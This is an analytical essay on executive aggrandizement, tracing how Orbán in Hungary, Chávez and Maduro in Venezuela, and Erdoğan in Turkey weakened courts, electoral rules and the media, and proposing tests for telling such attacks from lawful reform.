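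Replacing the constitution was, on its own, easy to defend. The amendment rule permitted it, and the old text was legally a much-amended version of the communist constitution of 1949, with a preamble that described it as provisional. It was harder to justify how many of the new laws were passed. The OSCE's election observers found in *Hungary Parliamentary Elections 6 April 2014* (OSCE/ODIHR, 2014) that individual members of parliament had introduced many of them. This avoided the public consultation that Hungarian law required for government bills.

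### The Constitutional Court

Fidesz began with appointments to the Constitutional Court. Several parties had to agree on a candidate until 2010, when parliament changed the rules so that the governing parties' votes were enough. Parliament then enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15, which gave Fidesz four more seats to fill.

Parliament also narrowed what the court could review. After the judges struck down a retroactive tax on severance pay in 2010, parliament took away most of the court's power over tax and budget laws. Until 2012 anyone could ask the court to review a law without having been harmed by it. From then on only a few office-holders could do so, mainly the government, the ombudsman or a quarter of the members of parliament. A quarter was 97 members. The Socialists had 59 seats and the green party LMP 16, so they needed help from Jobbik, a far-right party with 47, to bring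 a case.

The court resisted at first. In January 2013 it struck down a requirement that every voter register before an election, and parliament dropped the plan. But Fidesz could usually override a ruling by changing the constitution. The Fourth Amendment, passed in March 2013, repealed all the court's rulings from before 2012 and wrote into the Fundamental Law several provisions that the court had rejected. By Scheppele's count, Fidesz was about to reach a supermajority of its own appointees on the court that spring, three years after taking office.

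Each of these changes had a respectable reason. The Fundamental Law gave individuals a new right to complain to the court about violations of their own rights, which was likely to bring many more cases and so require more judges. Turkey had made the same pair of changes a year earlier. *Autocratic Legalism* describes critics in both countries who could not tell whether the government was packing the court or giving it the resources it needed.

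### Judges and other office-holders

Parliament lowered the retirement age for judges in the ordinary courts from 70 to 62. Hungary promotes judges by seniority, so the oldest judges ran the courts, and *Autocratic Legalism* reports that the change opened up nearly half of the lower-court presidencies. The head of a new National Judicial Office, a Fidesz ally, gained broad power over appointments. She and the chief prosecutor could also move any case to any court. These changes threatened the independence of the judges who hear politically sensitive cases. The government presented the new retirement age as modernization and the transfer of cases as a way to reduce backlogs.

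The Constitutional Court and the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against the retirement law in 2012. Orbán let the judges return, but not to the leadership posts they had held. Parliament abolished the power to transfer cases in 2013, after international criticism. Litigation reversed the plainly illegal parts of the reform but left the new court presidents in place.

Scheppele describes a similar technique at the audit office, the prosecution service, the election commission and other supervisory bodies. Parliament lengthened terms of office and required a supermajority for appointments, both standard ways to protect independence. In Hungary one party held the supermajority, so the rules protected its own appointees. National Election Commission members, for example, now serve nine years instead of four, and stay on if parliament cannot reach the two-thirds majority needed to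 replace them.

The European courts often ruled too late to matter. Parliament had cut short the data protection ombudsman's term, and the Court of Justice ruled this unlawful on 8 April 2014, two days after Fidesz won its second term.

### The electoral law

The 2011 electoral law cut parliament from 386 seats to 199. Voters now choose 106 members in single districts and 93 from national party lists. The official results, reproduced in the OSCE's reports on the two elections, show how Fidesz and KDNP fared under the old and new systems.

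| | 2010 (old law) | 2014 (new law) |
|---|---|---|
| List votes | 2,706,292 | 2,264,780 |
| Share of list votes | 52.7% | 45.0% |
| Single-member districts won | 173 of 176 | 96 of 106 |
| List seats won | 90 of 210 | 37 of 93 |
| Total seats | 263 of 386 | 133 of 199 |
| Share of seats | 68.1% | 66.8% |
| Seats needed for two-thirds | 258 | 133 |

In 2014 the alliance won about 440,000 fewer votes than in 2010, a drop of a sixth, but kept its two-thirds majority with no seat to spare. Its share of the seats was 1.29 times its share of the vote in 2010 and 1.48 times in 2014.

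Several rules in the new election law helped Fidesz. Under the old system, districts where nobody won outright held a second round, as 57 of the 176 did in 2010. The new law elects whoever leads after a single round, which puts a divided opposition at a disadvantage. In 2014 the left-wing alliance won 26 percent of the list vote and Jobbik 20 percent, but without a runoff neither could unite voters against Fidesz. The law also raised the share of seats filled from single-member districts, where the largest party gains most, from 46 to 53 percent.

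Another rule is called winner compensation. Suppose a Fidesz candidate wins a district with 20,000 votes, against 15,000 and 10,000 for two opponents. Under the old law, the losers' 25,000 votes counted towards their parties' national lists as compensation. The new law keeps that and also adds 4,999 votes to the Fidesz list, the winner's lead minus the one vote it needed to win. OSCE/ODIHR calculated that this change alone gave Fidesz six more seats. Without them it would have had 127 seats, or 64 percent.

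Parliament had also made it easier for ethnic Hungarians in neighbouring countries to become citizens, and the new law let citizens with no home in Hungary vote for the party lists by post. Hungary's National Election Office (2014) counted 128,429 valid postal ballots, of which 122,638 (95 percent) were for Fidesz. A list seat took about 88,000 votes in 2014, so these ballots gave Fidesz one or two seats. Hungarians who lived abroad but kept a home in Hungary had to vote in person at an embassy or consulate.

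The margin was so thin that any of these rules, or luck, could have decided the two-thirds majority. LSE's *Fidesz have won a clear victory in Hungary's elections*, written the morning after the vote, reports that the majority depended on one Budapest district, where the Fidesz candidate led by 37.61 percent to 37.57.

The new law explains only part of the gap between votes and seats. The old system already favored the winner, and in most systems built around single-member districts, a party with 45 percent of the vote would win a majority against two rivals with 26 and 20 percent. A purely proportional system with the same 5 percent threshold would have given Fidesz about 93 seats, short of a majority. The new rules mattered most in turning an ordinary majority into one that could change the constitution.

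The reform also looked reasonable, and parts of it were justified. Many democracies elect members of parliament in a single round. The old districts were badly unequal. In 2010 the largest had 74,249 registered voters and one of the smallest had 26,982. The Constitutional Court had told parliament in 2005 to fix this, but no government had. OSCE/ODIHR welcomed the new rule that districts should stay within 15 percent of the average size. But it criticized the majority for drawing the boundaries without transparency or an independent commission, and it recorded widespread allegations of gerrymandering. Parliament also wrote the boundaries into a cardinal law, so a later government would need a two-thirds majority to redraw them.

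Elections are also a check on the executive. Fidesz won again in 2018 with 49.27 percent of the vote and 133 seats, according to the Budapest Business Journal's *Final results confirm two-thirds Fidesz majority in parliament*. In 2020 parliament raised the number of districts in which a party must field candidates to run a national list from 27 to 71, which pushed the smaller opposition parties to run together. Six of them did so in 2022 and lost to Fidesz, which won 54 percent of the vote and 135 seats.

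### The media

Two laws passed in 2010 created a new media authority. Its governing Media Council supervises broadcasters and awards frequencies. Parliament elects the council's members by a two-thirds vote for nine-year terms, and Fidesz chose all of them. It is normal for a regulator to be elected by supermajority and to have the power to license broadcasters.

Media ownership changed more gradually, through private sales. OSCE/ODIHR found that by 2014 businesspeople with links to Fidesz were buying media outlets, and the state was directing its advertising to favoured companies. Hungary still had many newspapers and channels, but journalists increasingly censored themselves. Three of the five television stations the observers monitored covered nearly all of the Fidesz campaign in a positive tone and more than half of the opposition's in a negative one. The government also ran advertisements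 almost identical to the party's.

The largest opposition newspaper, *Népszabadság*, closed in 2016, shortly before its owner sold the publishing company to a firm close to Orbán's circle. In November 2018 pro-government owners donated more than 400 outlets to a single foundation. The government declared the merger of national strategic importance, which exempted it from review by the competition authority. In September 2020 the Media Council refused to renew the frequency of Klubrádió, a critical radio station, because of late paperwork and similar breaches. A Budapest court upheld the decision in February 2021, and the station went off the air. Each decision had a commercial or administrative explanation, but together they meant that many voters, particularly outside Budapest, rarely encountered criticism of the government.

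### Universities and civil society

Universities and civil society groups produce independent research, bring lawsuits and train people who may later oppose the government. In April 2017 parliament passed a law allowing foreign universities to award degrees in Hungary only if they had a campus in their home country and were covered by a treaty between the two states. The main target was Central European University, an American-accredited university that the financier George Soros had founded in Budapest. The government never signed the agreement that would have let the university stay, and it moved its American degrees to Vienna. In October 2020, after the move, the EU Court of Justice ruled that the law breached EU law.

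In 2021 parliament handed most state universities to foundations, on the argument that the universities would be more flexible and less dependent on the state. Ministers and other Fidesz politicians sat on many of the boards, and board members had no fixed terms.

A June 2017 law required civil society groups that received more than a set amount of funding from abroad to register and label themselves as foreign-supported. It could pass as a transparency measure, since other democracies also have disclosure rules for foreign money. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against it in 2020, and parliament repealed it the next year.

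*Autocratic Legalism* argues that governments of this kind rarely jail opponents or ban organizations. Instead, critics lose jobs, grants, advertising or premises. Courts seldom treat these losses as violations of rights, and outsiders can easily mistake them for bad luck.

### Why the parts matter together

Scheppele calls the result a "Frankenstate", after the monster Victor Frankenstein built from parts of different bodies. A government assembles it from rules that each exist in some reasonable democracy, and the harm comes from combining them. An observer who checks the rules one at a time will therefore find nothing wrong.

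Electoral districts are the clearest example. American states gerrymander, but they must keep districts nearly equal in size, and each state draws its own maps. Germany has allowed districts to vary by 15 percent above or below the average, but it distributes seats to match each party's national share of the vote. Hungary combined partisan boundaries with the German size tolerance, without the proportional distribution of seats. Under those rules, a vote in the smallest permitted district counts about 35 percent more than a vote in the largest, and the governing party decides which areas get the smaller districts.

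Hungary also restricted access to its Constitutional Court, so that members of parliament can request abstract review only if a quarter of them join the request. Germany has the same threshold, but any German state government can also request review, and opposition parties nearly always govern some of the states. Hungary has no such states, so the threshold leaves its opposition with far less protection.

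The Hungarian changes also supported one another. The two-thirds majority let Fidesz choose the constitutional judges, and a friendly court was unlikely to strike down the electoral law. The electoral law and the friendly media helped to renew the two-thirds majority, which Fidesz then used to fill the next vacancies. Some rules would have mattered only if Fidesz lost. Scheppele points to a Budget Council of party loyalists that could veto, with no deadline, any budget that added to the debt. If parliament had not passed a budget by 31 March, the president could dissolve it, so the council and a loyal president could together have brought down a new government in its first year.

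Winner compensation and single-round districts could work against Orbán because they reward the largest party, whichever it is. When he lost in 2026, they helped give his opponent 71 percent of the seats, a figure Scheppele reports in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (2026).

### The government's defence

Fidesz defended its changes by pointing to its electoral mandate. After the 2014 election, Orbán said the result endorsed the government's policies, according to the Hungarian government's *Prime Minister: Hungarian voters said no to hatred*. Its alliance did win every national parliamentary election from 2010 to 2022 by a wide margin. Scheppele replies that an election entitles the winner to govern for a term but not to weaken the conditions for the next election, because voters must be able to withdraw the mandate they gave.

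The government's claim to a mandate from voters is strongest for 2010, when the OSCE found a level playing field, although Orbán had not campaigned on a new constitution. It is weaker from 2014 on, because the government's own laws helped to produce the election results it cited. OSCE/ODIHR concluded that Fidesz had an undue advantage in the 2014 election from campaign rules, biased coverage and the blurring of party and state.

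For each disputed rule, Fidesz could also point to a similar one in another European democracy, and officials said that Hungary had already met the standards for joining the European Union. Scheppele concedes that these comparisons are often accurate for each individual rule, but argues that Fidesz copied the rules without the safeguards that limited them in the other countries.

That reply is sound, but anyone can allege a dangerous combination in any large reform, so the critics have to show how the rules interact. They can do this in detail for district boundaries and access to the Constitutional Court. Their case is much weaker against the smaller parliament or the individual right of complaint, which would pass as ordinary reforms in most countries.

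## Gradual takeovers in Venezuela and Turkey

Viktor Orbán rewrote most of the rules that could hold him back, but Hungarian voters still removed him in 2026. Hugo Chávez of Venezuela and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Turkey also came to power through fair elections, then used votes and laws to weaken one check on their power after another. Unlike Orbán, each survived a failed military coup. Venezuela's government, under Chávez's successor, appears to have lost the 2024 presidential election by a wide margin and stayed in office anyway. Turkey's government has not yet had to decide whether to accept such a defeat, but the country's courts have jailed the politician most likely to beat Erdoğan.

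### How Chávez gained control, 1999 to 2009

Chávez, a former lieutenant colonel, had led a failed coup in 1992. He won the presidency in December 1998 with 56 percent of the vote, as the two parties that had dominated politics for forty years collapsed. His opponents held most seats in Congress, so he looked for a way around it. The constitution of 1961 had no procedure for electing an assembly to write a new one, but in January 1999 the Supreme Court let the government ask voters whether they wanted such an assembly. In April about 88 percent voted yes, on a turnout below 40 percent. The voting system then gave Chávez's allies more than 90 percent of the assembly's seats on a much smaller share of the vote.

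The Supreme Court had ruled that the old constitution still bound the assembly, but the assembly ignored the ruling. In August 1999 it declared an emergency in the courts, began dismissing judges and took over much of the work of Congress. A majority of the Supreme Court accepted the emergency. The court's president, Cecilia Sosa, resigned, saying the court had committed suicide to escape assassination. Voters approved the new constitution in December, and a week later the assembly closed both Congress and the Supreme Court and appointed new judges. The new constitution lengthened the presidential term from five years to six and allowed immediate re-election, which the old one had barred. Rafael Correa followed a similar sequence in Ecuador eight years later.

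In late 2001 Chávez issued 49 decrees under delegated powers, including new laws on land and oil, and the opposition responded with strikes and marches. On 11 April 2002 gunfire at a mass march killed about 19 people, and senior officers forced Chávez out. Pedro Carmona, the head of the main business federation, took the presidency the next day and dissolved the legislature and the Supreme Court by decree. Some officers who had wanted Chávez gone opposed the dissolutions, and loyal troops and large crowds brought him back within two days.

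Over the next few years, Chávez took control of the institutions that had opposed him. Managers at PDVSA, the state oil company, had joined the protests of April 2002 and helped lead a two-month shutdown that began that December. Chávez dismissed about 18,000 employees, nearly half the workforce. He could then spend oil money on popular social programmes with little oversight from the legislature.

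The Supreme Court had also angered Chávez in August 2002 by refusing to put four senior officers on trial, on the grounds that they had filled a vacuum of power. In May 2004 the pro-government majority in the legislature passed a law that enlarged the court from 20 judges to 32 and let a simple majority choose judges if three attempts at a two-thirds vote failed. The legislature appointed 17 new judges that December.

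The government moved against broadcasters last. A 2004 law gave regulators broad grounds to punish radio and television stations. In 2007 the government refused to renew the licence of RCTV, a popular channel that had supported the coup and had shown films and cartoons while crowds demanded Chávez's return.

The opposition also made Chávez's takeover easier. After losing the August 2004 referendum on recalling him, it boycotted the 2005 legislative election, and his allies won all 167 seats. A government legislator had published the names of those who signed the recall petition, and many of them lost state jobs or contracts.

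Chávez's last major step was to end term limits. In *Prof. Corrales*, an interview by Gultasli, Javier Corrales calls the date on which a president's term expires probably the strongest check on presidential power. In December 2007 Venezuelans narrowly rejected a package of constitutional changes that would have let Chávez run indefinitely. He accepted the result, but fourteen months later he held another referendum on term limits alone, this time for all elected offices, and won with about 55 percent of the vote. Until his death in March 2013, Chávez governed under a system tilted heavily in his favor, but he could still lose a national vote, as he had in 2007.

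### From lost election to open autocracy, 2015 to 2024

Nicolás Maduro, Chávez's chosen successor, won the presidency in April 2013 by about 1.5 percentage points and soon faced an economic collapse. In December 2015 the opposition won 112 of the 167 seats in the legislature, just enough for the two-thirds majority that would have let it call a constituent assembly.

Maduro's side used the courts to undo the opposition's victory in the December 2015 legislative election. The outgoing legislature appointed 13 new Supreme Court judges. A week later the court suspended the election of four legislators from the state of Amazonas, three of them from the opposition, which left the opposition without its two-thirds majority. When the new legislature seated the three opposition members anyway, the court held it in contempt and declared its acts void. During 2016 the judges blocked almost every law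 the legislature passed and let Maduro adopt a budget without its approval.

Venezuela's constitution still allowed voters to recall the president halfway through a term. The opposition had completed the first stage of a recall petition against Maduro when the electoral council suspended the process on 20 October 2016, citing fraud claims that several lower courts had accepted. The suspension closed the only lawful way for voters to remove him before his term ended. It is therefore the best date for the end of Venezuelan democracy under Przeworski's definition, which requires that voters be free to remove a government. A definition that requires a level playing field would put the date years earlier.

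On 29 March 2017 the Supreme Court announced that it would exercise the legislature's powers itself as long as it held the legislature in contempt. Luisa Ortega, the attorney general and until then a government loyalist, called this a break in the constitutional order. The court withdrew the most controversial passages within days, but protests had begun. On 1 May Maduro announced a new constituent assembly. Unlike Chávez in 1999, he did not first ask voters whether they wanted one.

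The opposition boycotted the 30 July election for the assembly, and government supporters filled the seats. The electoral council reported that 8.1 million people had voted. Smartmatic, which supplied the voting machines, said the council had inflated turnout by at least a million. The assembly dismissed Ortega on its second day and took over the power to legislate on 18 August. It sat until the end of 2020 and never produced a constitution. The elected legislature kept meeting, but no ministry or military unit carried out its decisions. More than 120 people died in the 2017 protests.

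Maduro won re-election in 2018 after the authorities had barred the main opposition parties. For the July 2024 election they disqualified the opposition's most popular leader, María Corina Machado, and Edmundo González, a little-known former diplomat, ran in her place. The electoral council declared Maduro the winner with about 52 percent but never published results by polling station. Printed tallies that opposition volunteers collected from more than four-fifths of the voting machines showed González winning by roughly two to one. The Supreme Court upheld Maduro's victory, and González fled to Spain. By then strategic manipulation, such as keeping rivals off the ballot, no longer guaranteed a majority, and the government resorted to the blatant fraud that Bermeo describes as increasingly rare.

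### Venezuela without Maduro

The United States charged Maduro with narco-terrorism and ended his presidency by capturing him in a military operation in January 2026 (Xinhua, *Venezuela's acting president says "revamped" electoral body to organize future elections*, 2026). His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president, so the governing party kept control of the state.

The government and part of the opposition began talks in August under American supervision (Prieto Amador, *EEUU tutela un lento acercamiento entre chavismo y oposición*, 2026). Machado was not included. She returned to Venezuela in late October, and her party said she was ready to meet Rodríguez (Ruiz, *Machado Ready to Meet Delcy Rodríguez*, 2026). Days later Rodríguez promised elections under a renewed electoral authority, but set no date. She argued that only someone with deep knowledge of the Venezuelan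 state can lead the transition (MercoPress, *I am the right person*, 2026). When talks resumed in November, the organizers again left Machado out (Sofia, *Venezuela retoma diálogo político sem a presença de María Corina Machado*, 2026).

By the end of that month the talks had slowed. Moleiro (2026), in *Las jornadas de diálogo*, a column sympathetic to the opposition but sceptical of its optimism, reported no progress on an electoral timetable and thought a new Supreme Court might not be appointed until January 2027. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, has said only that elections in 2027 would be ideal. Removing Maduro has not restored the checks that he and Chávez dismantled. The negotiators now have to rebuild the court and the electoral council, two of the bodies that made the takeover possible.

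### Turkey before the coup attempt

Erdoğan's Justice and Development Party (AKP) won its first election in November 2002 with 34 percent of the vote, but took almost two-thirds of the seats because most other parties fell below the 10 percent threshold for entering parliament. Its vote share rose in 2007 and again in 2011. Bermeo notes that parliament passed more than 500 laws in the party's first two years in office. A revised penal code in 2004 exposed journalists to prosecution over subjects the authorities considered controversial, and Erdoğan and the state later used defamation laws widely against critics. Journalists also faced pressure because many newspapers and channels belonged to holding companies that relied on government contracts. Bermeo reports that more than eighty journalists lost their jobs during the Gezi Park protests of 2013.

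In September 2010, 58 percent of Turkish voters approved a package of some two dozen constitutional changes. It enlarged the Constitutional Court and gave the president the power to name 14 of its 17 judges. It also enlarged the High Council of Judges and Prosecutors, which appoints and disciplines the judiciary. Many liberals voted for the package, and the European Commission welcomed it, partly because it let civilian courts try military officers and removed the immunity of the generals who had seized power in 1980. Bermeo writes that the package also moved decisions on party bans from the courts to parliament. That clause had in fact fallen three votes short in parliament and never reached the voters.

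Erdoğan's most useful allies in the judiciary and police were followers of Fethullah Gülen, a preacher living in the United States. Prosecutors linked to his movement had jailed hundreds of military officers for alleged coup plots, partly on forged evidence. The alliance broke down, and in December 2013 investigators arrested the sons of several ministers for corruption. Parliament responded in February 2014 with a law that gave the justice minister power over appointments to the High Council and over the board that disciplines judges. By Bermeo's account, more than 3,000 sitting judges lost their posts within six months. The Constitutional Court struck down much of the law that April, but its ruling did not apply retroactively, so the personnel changes stood, as Orbán's new court presidents had stayed in place in Hungary.

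### Emergency rule and the executive presidency

On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the army tried to seize power. Soldiers blocked bridges in Istanbul and jets bombed parliament. Erdoğan appeared on television by video call and asked people to go out into the streets, and the attempt collapsed by morning. The plotters killed about 250 people. The government blamed Gülen, who denied any part in it.

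The next day the High Council suspended 2,745 judges and prosecutors, which suggests that officials had prepared lists beforehand. The government declared a state of emergency on 20 July and kept it in force for two years. It used emergency decrees to dismiss about 125,000 public employees, including roughly 4,000 judges and prosecutors, and to close more than a hundred media outlets. In October the Constitutional Court, two of whose members had been arrested, ruled that it could not review emergency decrees.

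Erdoğan had wanted an executive presidency for years, but the AKP held only about 317 seats, and a constitutional amendment needed 330 votes to go to a referendum. After the coup attempt, the leader of the far-right Nationalist Movement Party, who had opposed the change, offered his support. In April 2017, with the state of emergency still in force, voters approved the amendments with 51.4 percent of the vote. During the count, the electoral board decided to accept ballots that lacked the required official stamp. The amendments abolished the post of prime minister and let the president govern partly by decree and lead a party while in office. They also let the president and parliament between them choose every member of the council that appoints judges.

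Erdoğan could still lose elections. Ekrem İmamoğlu of the Republican People's Party (CHP), the main opposition party, won the Istanbul mayoral election in March 2019 by about 13,000 votes. The electoral board annulled the result because some polling officials were not civil servants, but it let stand the other contests those officials had supervised that day. İmamoğlu won the rerun in June by about 800,000 votes. Erdoğan narrowly won a presidential runoff in 2023, and in 2024 the CHP beat the AKP nationwide in local elections.

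### The case against the mayor of Istanbul

In March 2025 Istanbul University annulled İmamoğlu's degree, and the constitution requires a president to have one. Police detained him the next day. On the day his party held a primary to make him its presidential candidate, a court jailed him pending trial. The main trial, on corruption in the city government, opened in March 2026. *İmamoğlu begins 4-day defense in corruption trial* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that prosecutors want between 828 and 2,352 years in prison for bribery, bid-rigging and other offences, all of which he denies. In a separate espionage case they want 15 to 20 years and a ban from politics, according to *İmamoğlu stands trial in espionage e case* (Hürriyet Daily News). In a third case he is accused of forgery in connection with his degree. The next hearing in that case is on 25 December, according to *İmamoğlu faces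 3 hearings on same day* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026).

In May 2026 judges also annulled the 2023 congress at which the CHP had chosen Özgür Özel as leader, and reinstated Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu, who had lost the 2023 presidential election to Erdoğan, according to Al-Monitor's *Turkey's ousted opposition leader says preparing for possible new party* (2026). Özel announced a new party in July, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Özel's new party eyes 90-plus lawmakers from CHP* reported that about 90 members of parliament were expected to follow him. The new party, Yeni, is now the main opposition.

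On 14 October, hours before İmamoğlu was to begin his defence, police raided Halk TV, the country's most-watched news channel, which is close to the new party. The authorities paused its broadcast and appointed a trustee to run it, according to Medyascope's *Corruption trial targeting imprisoned Istanbul Mayor resumes* (2026). On the second day, prosecutors opened another investigation, this time into what İmamoğlu had said in court. In early December the court adjourned the main trial to 4 January 2027. By then the trial had 436 defendants, and the judges kept 37 of them in custody, according to *‘İmamoğlu suç örgütü’ davası 4 Ocak'a ertelendi* (2026), a report in the pro-government newspaper Yeni Akit.

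No court has yet ruled on the corruption charges, and some of them could be true, since Turkish city governments of every party award large contracts. But the charges cannot explain the cancelled degree, the forced change of party leader or the raid on the channel. Freedom House, an American organization that rates political rights, downgraded Turkey from "partly free" to "not free" for 2017, after the referendum. The opposition's victories in 2019 and 2024 are a reason to date the start of autocracy later. Under Przeworski's test, Turkey became an open autocracy in March 2025, when the state removed Erdoğan's strongest rival from the contest. That judgement is provisional, because another opposition candidate might still win the next presidential election, due by 2028.

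### What the failed coups changed

The failed coups of 2002 in Venezuela and 2016 in Turkey probably strengthened both leaders. Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin suggest why in *The Rush To Personalize*. A ruler usually has to gather power carefully, because allies who feel threatened may stage a coup. After a coup has failed, the ruler knows that the danger is real and knows which factions are disloyal. The remaining allies fear exclusion and have less reason to think that a second attempt would work. Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, for example, shared power with eleven other officers until a failed coup in 1975. He then cut their council to five members and abolished it two years later.

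Timoneda and colleagues tested the idea on dictatorships in 114 countries between 1946 and 2010. They used synthetic controls, a method that combines data from similar countries without a failed coup to estimate what would have happened had the coup attempt not occurred. Dictators' personal power rose sharply after failed coups, but not after failed assassinations or the outbreak of civil war, which come from outside the regime and do not expose opponents within it.

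Those results cover only dictatorships, and Venezuela in 2002 was not one. Timoneda and colleagues also cite conflicting research on failed coups. Clayton Thyne and Jonathan Powell found that leaders who survive a coup sometimes liberalize to remove its causes, but a later reanalysis did not find this effect. A review of African cases concluded that a failed coup may push a country further in the direction it was already heading.

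That last finding fits Venezuela and Turkey best. Chávez had replaced the constitution and the Supreme Court more than two years before the coup against him, and Erdoğan had removed thousands of judges about two years before his. The failed coups made these takeovers faster and larger, most clearly in Turkey, where within nine months Erdoğan had dismissed tens of thousands of people and won an amendment that he had lacked the votes to pass. In Venezuela the effect was slower and harder to distinguish from the effect of the oil shutdown, since two years passed before the government enlarged the court. Failed attempts to remove a leader by other means can have a similar effect. Corrales observes that an incumbent's defenders present any attempt to remove him without an election as proof that the other side is cheating, and that Donald Trump emerged stronger from each impeachment.

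Executive aggrandizement does not require a failed coup. Orbán captured Hungary's Constitutional Court in about three years without one. A failed coup may matter more when a leader has lost an election and must decide whether to leave. Chávez and Erdoğan both used failed coups against them to purge their armed forces, and Venezuela's army stood by Maduro in 2017 and 2024. Three countries are too few to settle this, and oil money and Maduro's fear of prosecution would also explain why he stayed.

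### Taking power in self-defence

Bermeo argues that leaders who weaken checks are often trying to prevent a repeat of earlier attacks on elected governments. She names Erdoğan as an example, and Turkey's history supports her. The army had forced out governments in 1960, 1971, 1980 and 1997. In 1999 Erdoğan, a former mayor of Istanbul, spent four months in prison for reciting a poem. In 2007 the general staff threatened to intervene over his party's choice of president, and in 2008 six of the eleven Constitutional Court judges voted to ban the party, one fewer than they needed. Chávez had equally strong reason to distrust the court that excused the officers who overthrew him.

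A real threat can justify some measures and not others. Letting civilian courts try officers dealt directly with the danger of a coup, but ending term limits in Venezuela, suing critics for defamation and jailing the mayor who had beaten the AKP did not. In Turkey in 2014, self-defense and self-interest are hard to separate, because Gülen's followers in the judiciary were acting as a faction and the ministers they were investigating had reason to fear the investigations. A defensive motive also doesn't protect voters, since a court that a leader packs out of fear of soldiers can still cancel a recall petition.

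### Two kinds of takeover, or two phases

Venezuela in 2017 is a test case for whether self-coups and executive aggrandizement are separate kinds of takeover. Judges acted first, in March, but they were allies of the government, and Maduro himself announced the constituent assembly that took over the legislature's work. The crisis built up over 20 months, but its decisive part took less than five months, which is sudden compared with the years of small steps before it.

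It is harder to establish that Maduro acted illegally. The constitution reserves the power to call a constituent assembly for the people and lists the president among those who may take the initiative. Maduro's government took this to mean that he could call one by decree. His critics replied that the initiative only starts a process that voters must approve, as they had in 1999. The Supreme Court, which his own party had filled, sided with Maduro. Once an executive controls the judges, nobody inside the country with the authority to rule on a self-coup will call it one. Outside observers therefore have to read the constitution for themselves. Maduro's critics have the better case, because a president who could call an assembly alone could replace any legislature he lost control of.

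By Goldsmith's definition, Maduro carried out a self-coup in 2017, after 18 years of aggrandizement, but by Bermeo's he did not, because the 1999 constitution formally remained in force. Davidson describes Venezuela as the best example of an executive coup. That description fits this episode well, but in Bermeo's terms it does not fit Chávez's years in power.

Self-coups and executive aggrandizement are better understood as different kinds of act, and one takeover can include both. They differ in the reactions they provoke. In Venezuela, enlarging the court in 2004 caused little unrest, while the events of 2017 brought four months of protest and American sanctions on Maduro. Either can come first. Fujimori began with a self-coup and moved on to aggrandizement, while Maduro used force after his side had lost its legislative majority. Venezuela's earlier aggrandizement also made the later phase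 possible, since the judges who disabled the legislature owed their posts to it.

Turkey reached a similar position without a clear self-coup. Erdoğan followed constitutional procedure when he declared a state of emergency in 2016, and parliament approved it. Voters ratified the executive presidency, and judges jailed İmamoğlu and removed the leader of his party. A gradual takeover therefore does not have to end in a sudden seizure of power. A leader who keeps a majority, or whose courts can remove the rivals who threaten it, may never need one.

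## Telling an attack on democracy from lawful reform

Almost any reform of a court, a parliament or an electoral system changes a check on the executive, and elected governments need to be free to make them. Even Turkey's 2010 constitutional package, which gave the president most appointments to the Constitutional Court, contained changes that liberals had good reasons to support. When a government has the votes and follows the rules, observers need a test other than legality to tell executive aggrandizement from ordinary lawmaking.

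Riedl, McCoy and colleagues compare fifteen countries in *Pathways of Democratic Backsliding, Resistance, and (Partial) Recoveries* and find that leaders who erode democracy most often work through a disciplined majority in the legislature. Early steps on this route, such as changes to party bylaws or parliamentary procedure, look harmless, so opponents are slow to unite. They suggest that the attack becomes visible once laws clearly suppress rights, cover up corruption, restrict the opposition or shield the leader from oversight. By then the opposition may have few means left to resist.

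### Five tests and where they fail

It is hard to tell an attack on democracy from a lawful reform by asking whether the leader intends to keep power, because nobody can observe a motive and every leader can give a public reason. A leader who sincerely believes that only he can save the country may also do more damage than a cynic. Outsiders can, however, check whether a measure suits its stated purpose. Hungary's government said it was modernizing the courts when it cut the judges' retirement age to 62, yet it was raising the general pension age to 65 at the time. A mismatch like this is good evidence of a hidden purpose, but it can also come from careless drafting.

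One test is whether a change would help a leader stay in office even after losing the voters' support. The condition is needed because popular policies also help incumbents win. Grillo and colleagues call this effect φ in their model. The test comes closest to what Przeworski's definition of democracy requires, but observers can seldom measure the effect until a leader loses support. The test also misses leaders who gain arbitrary power over people's lives while elections stay clean.

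**Reversibility.** It helps to ask whether a majority has made a change that its successors will find harder to reverse than it was to make. Fidesz did this when it wrote its new electoral districts into a law that only two-thirds of parliament can amend. Asking only whether a later government could undo the change is less revealing, because many of the best constitutional rules, such as bills of rights, are deliberately hard to undo, while an ordinary law that drives a newspaper out of business can do permanent damage.

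Scheppele uses the term "Frankenstate" to argue that individually harmless rules can be harmful together, and V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index measures their combined effect numerically. But no natural threshold marks the point where reform becomes an attack, and the combined effect becomes clear only after most of the changes have been made. Whether a change counts as an attack also depends on the starting point. Dismissing judges damages a healthy court but may repair one that an earlier government packed.

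One test is whether a rule binds the government and its opponents equally. This helps identify selective enforcement, such as the annulment of İmamoğlu's first victory in Istanbul in 2019, but it often misses neutrally worded rules that favor one side. Turkey's 10 percent threshold for entering parliament applied to every party, but Erdoğan's gained most from it in 2002. The test can also make a justified prosecution of an opposition politician look like an attack on democracy.

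The most important test is how a change affects a leader's chance of losing office, as long as the test also covers whether courts and legislators can stop the leader between elections. The other four tests are best treated as evidence about that effect.

### Roosevelt's plan for the Supreme Court

President Franklin D. Roosevelt won 46 of the 48 states in November 1936, and his Democrats held more than three-quarters of the seats in both chambers of Congress. The main obstacle left was the Supreme Court, which had struck down two central parts of his economic programme, the National Industrial Recovery Act in 1935 and the Agricultural Adjustment Act in 1936. On 5 February 1937 Roosevelt asked Congress to let him appoint an extra justice, up to six in total, for each one who stayed on more than six months past the age of 70. Six of the nine justices were already old enough, so he could have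 enlarged the court to fifteen at once.

Roosevelt's 1937 plan to enlarge the Supreme Court was lawful, since the Constitution leaves the court's size to Congress, which had changed it several times, most recently in 1869. But his stated reason did not justify the plan. He said that elderly judges could not keep up with their work, and Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes replied in a letter to the Senate that the court was up to date. In a radio address that March, Roosevelt was more candid, saying the country had to "save the Constitution from the Court and the Court from itself".

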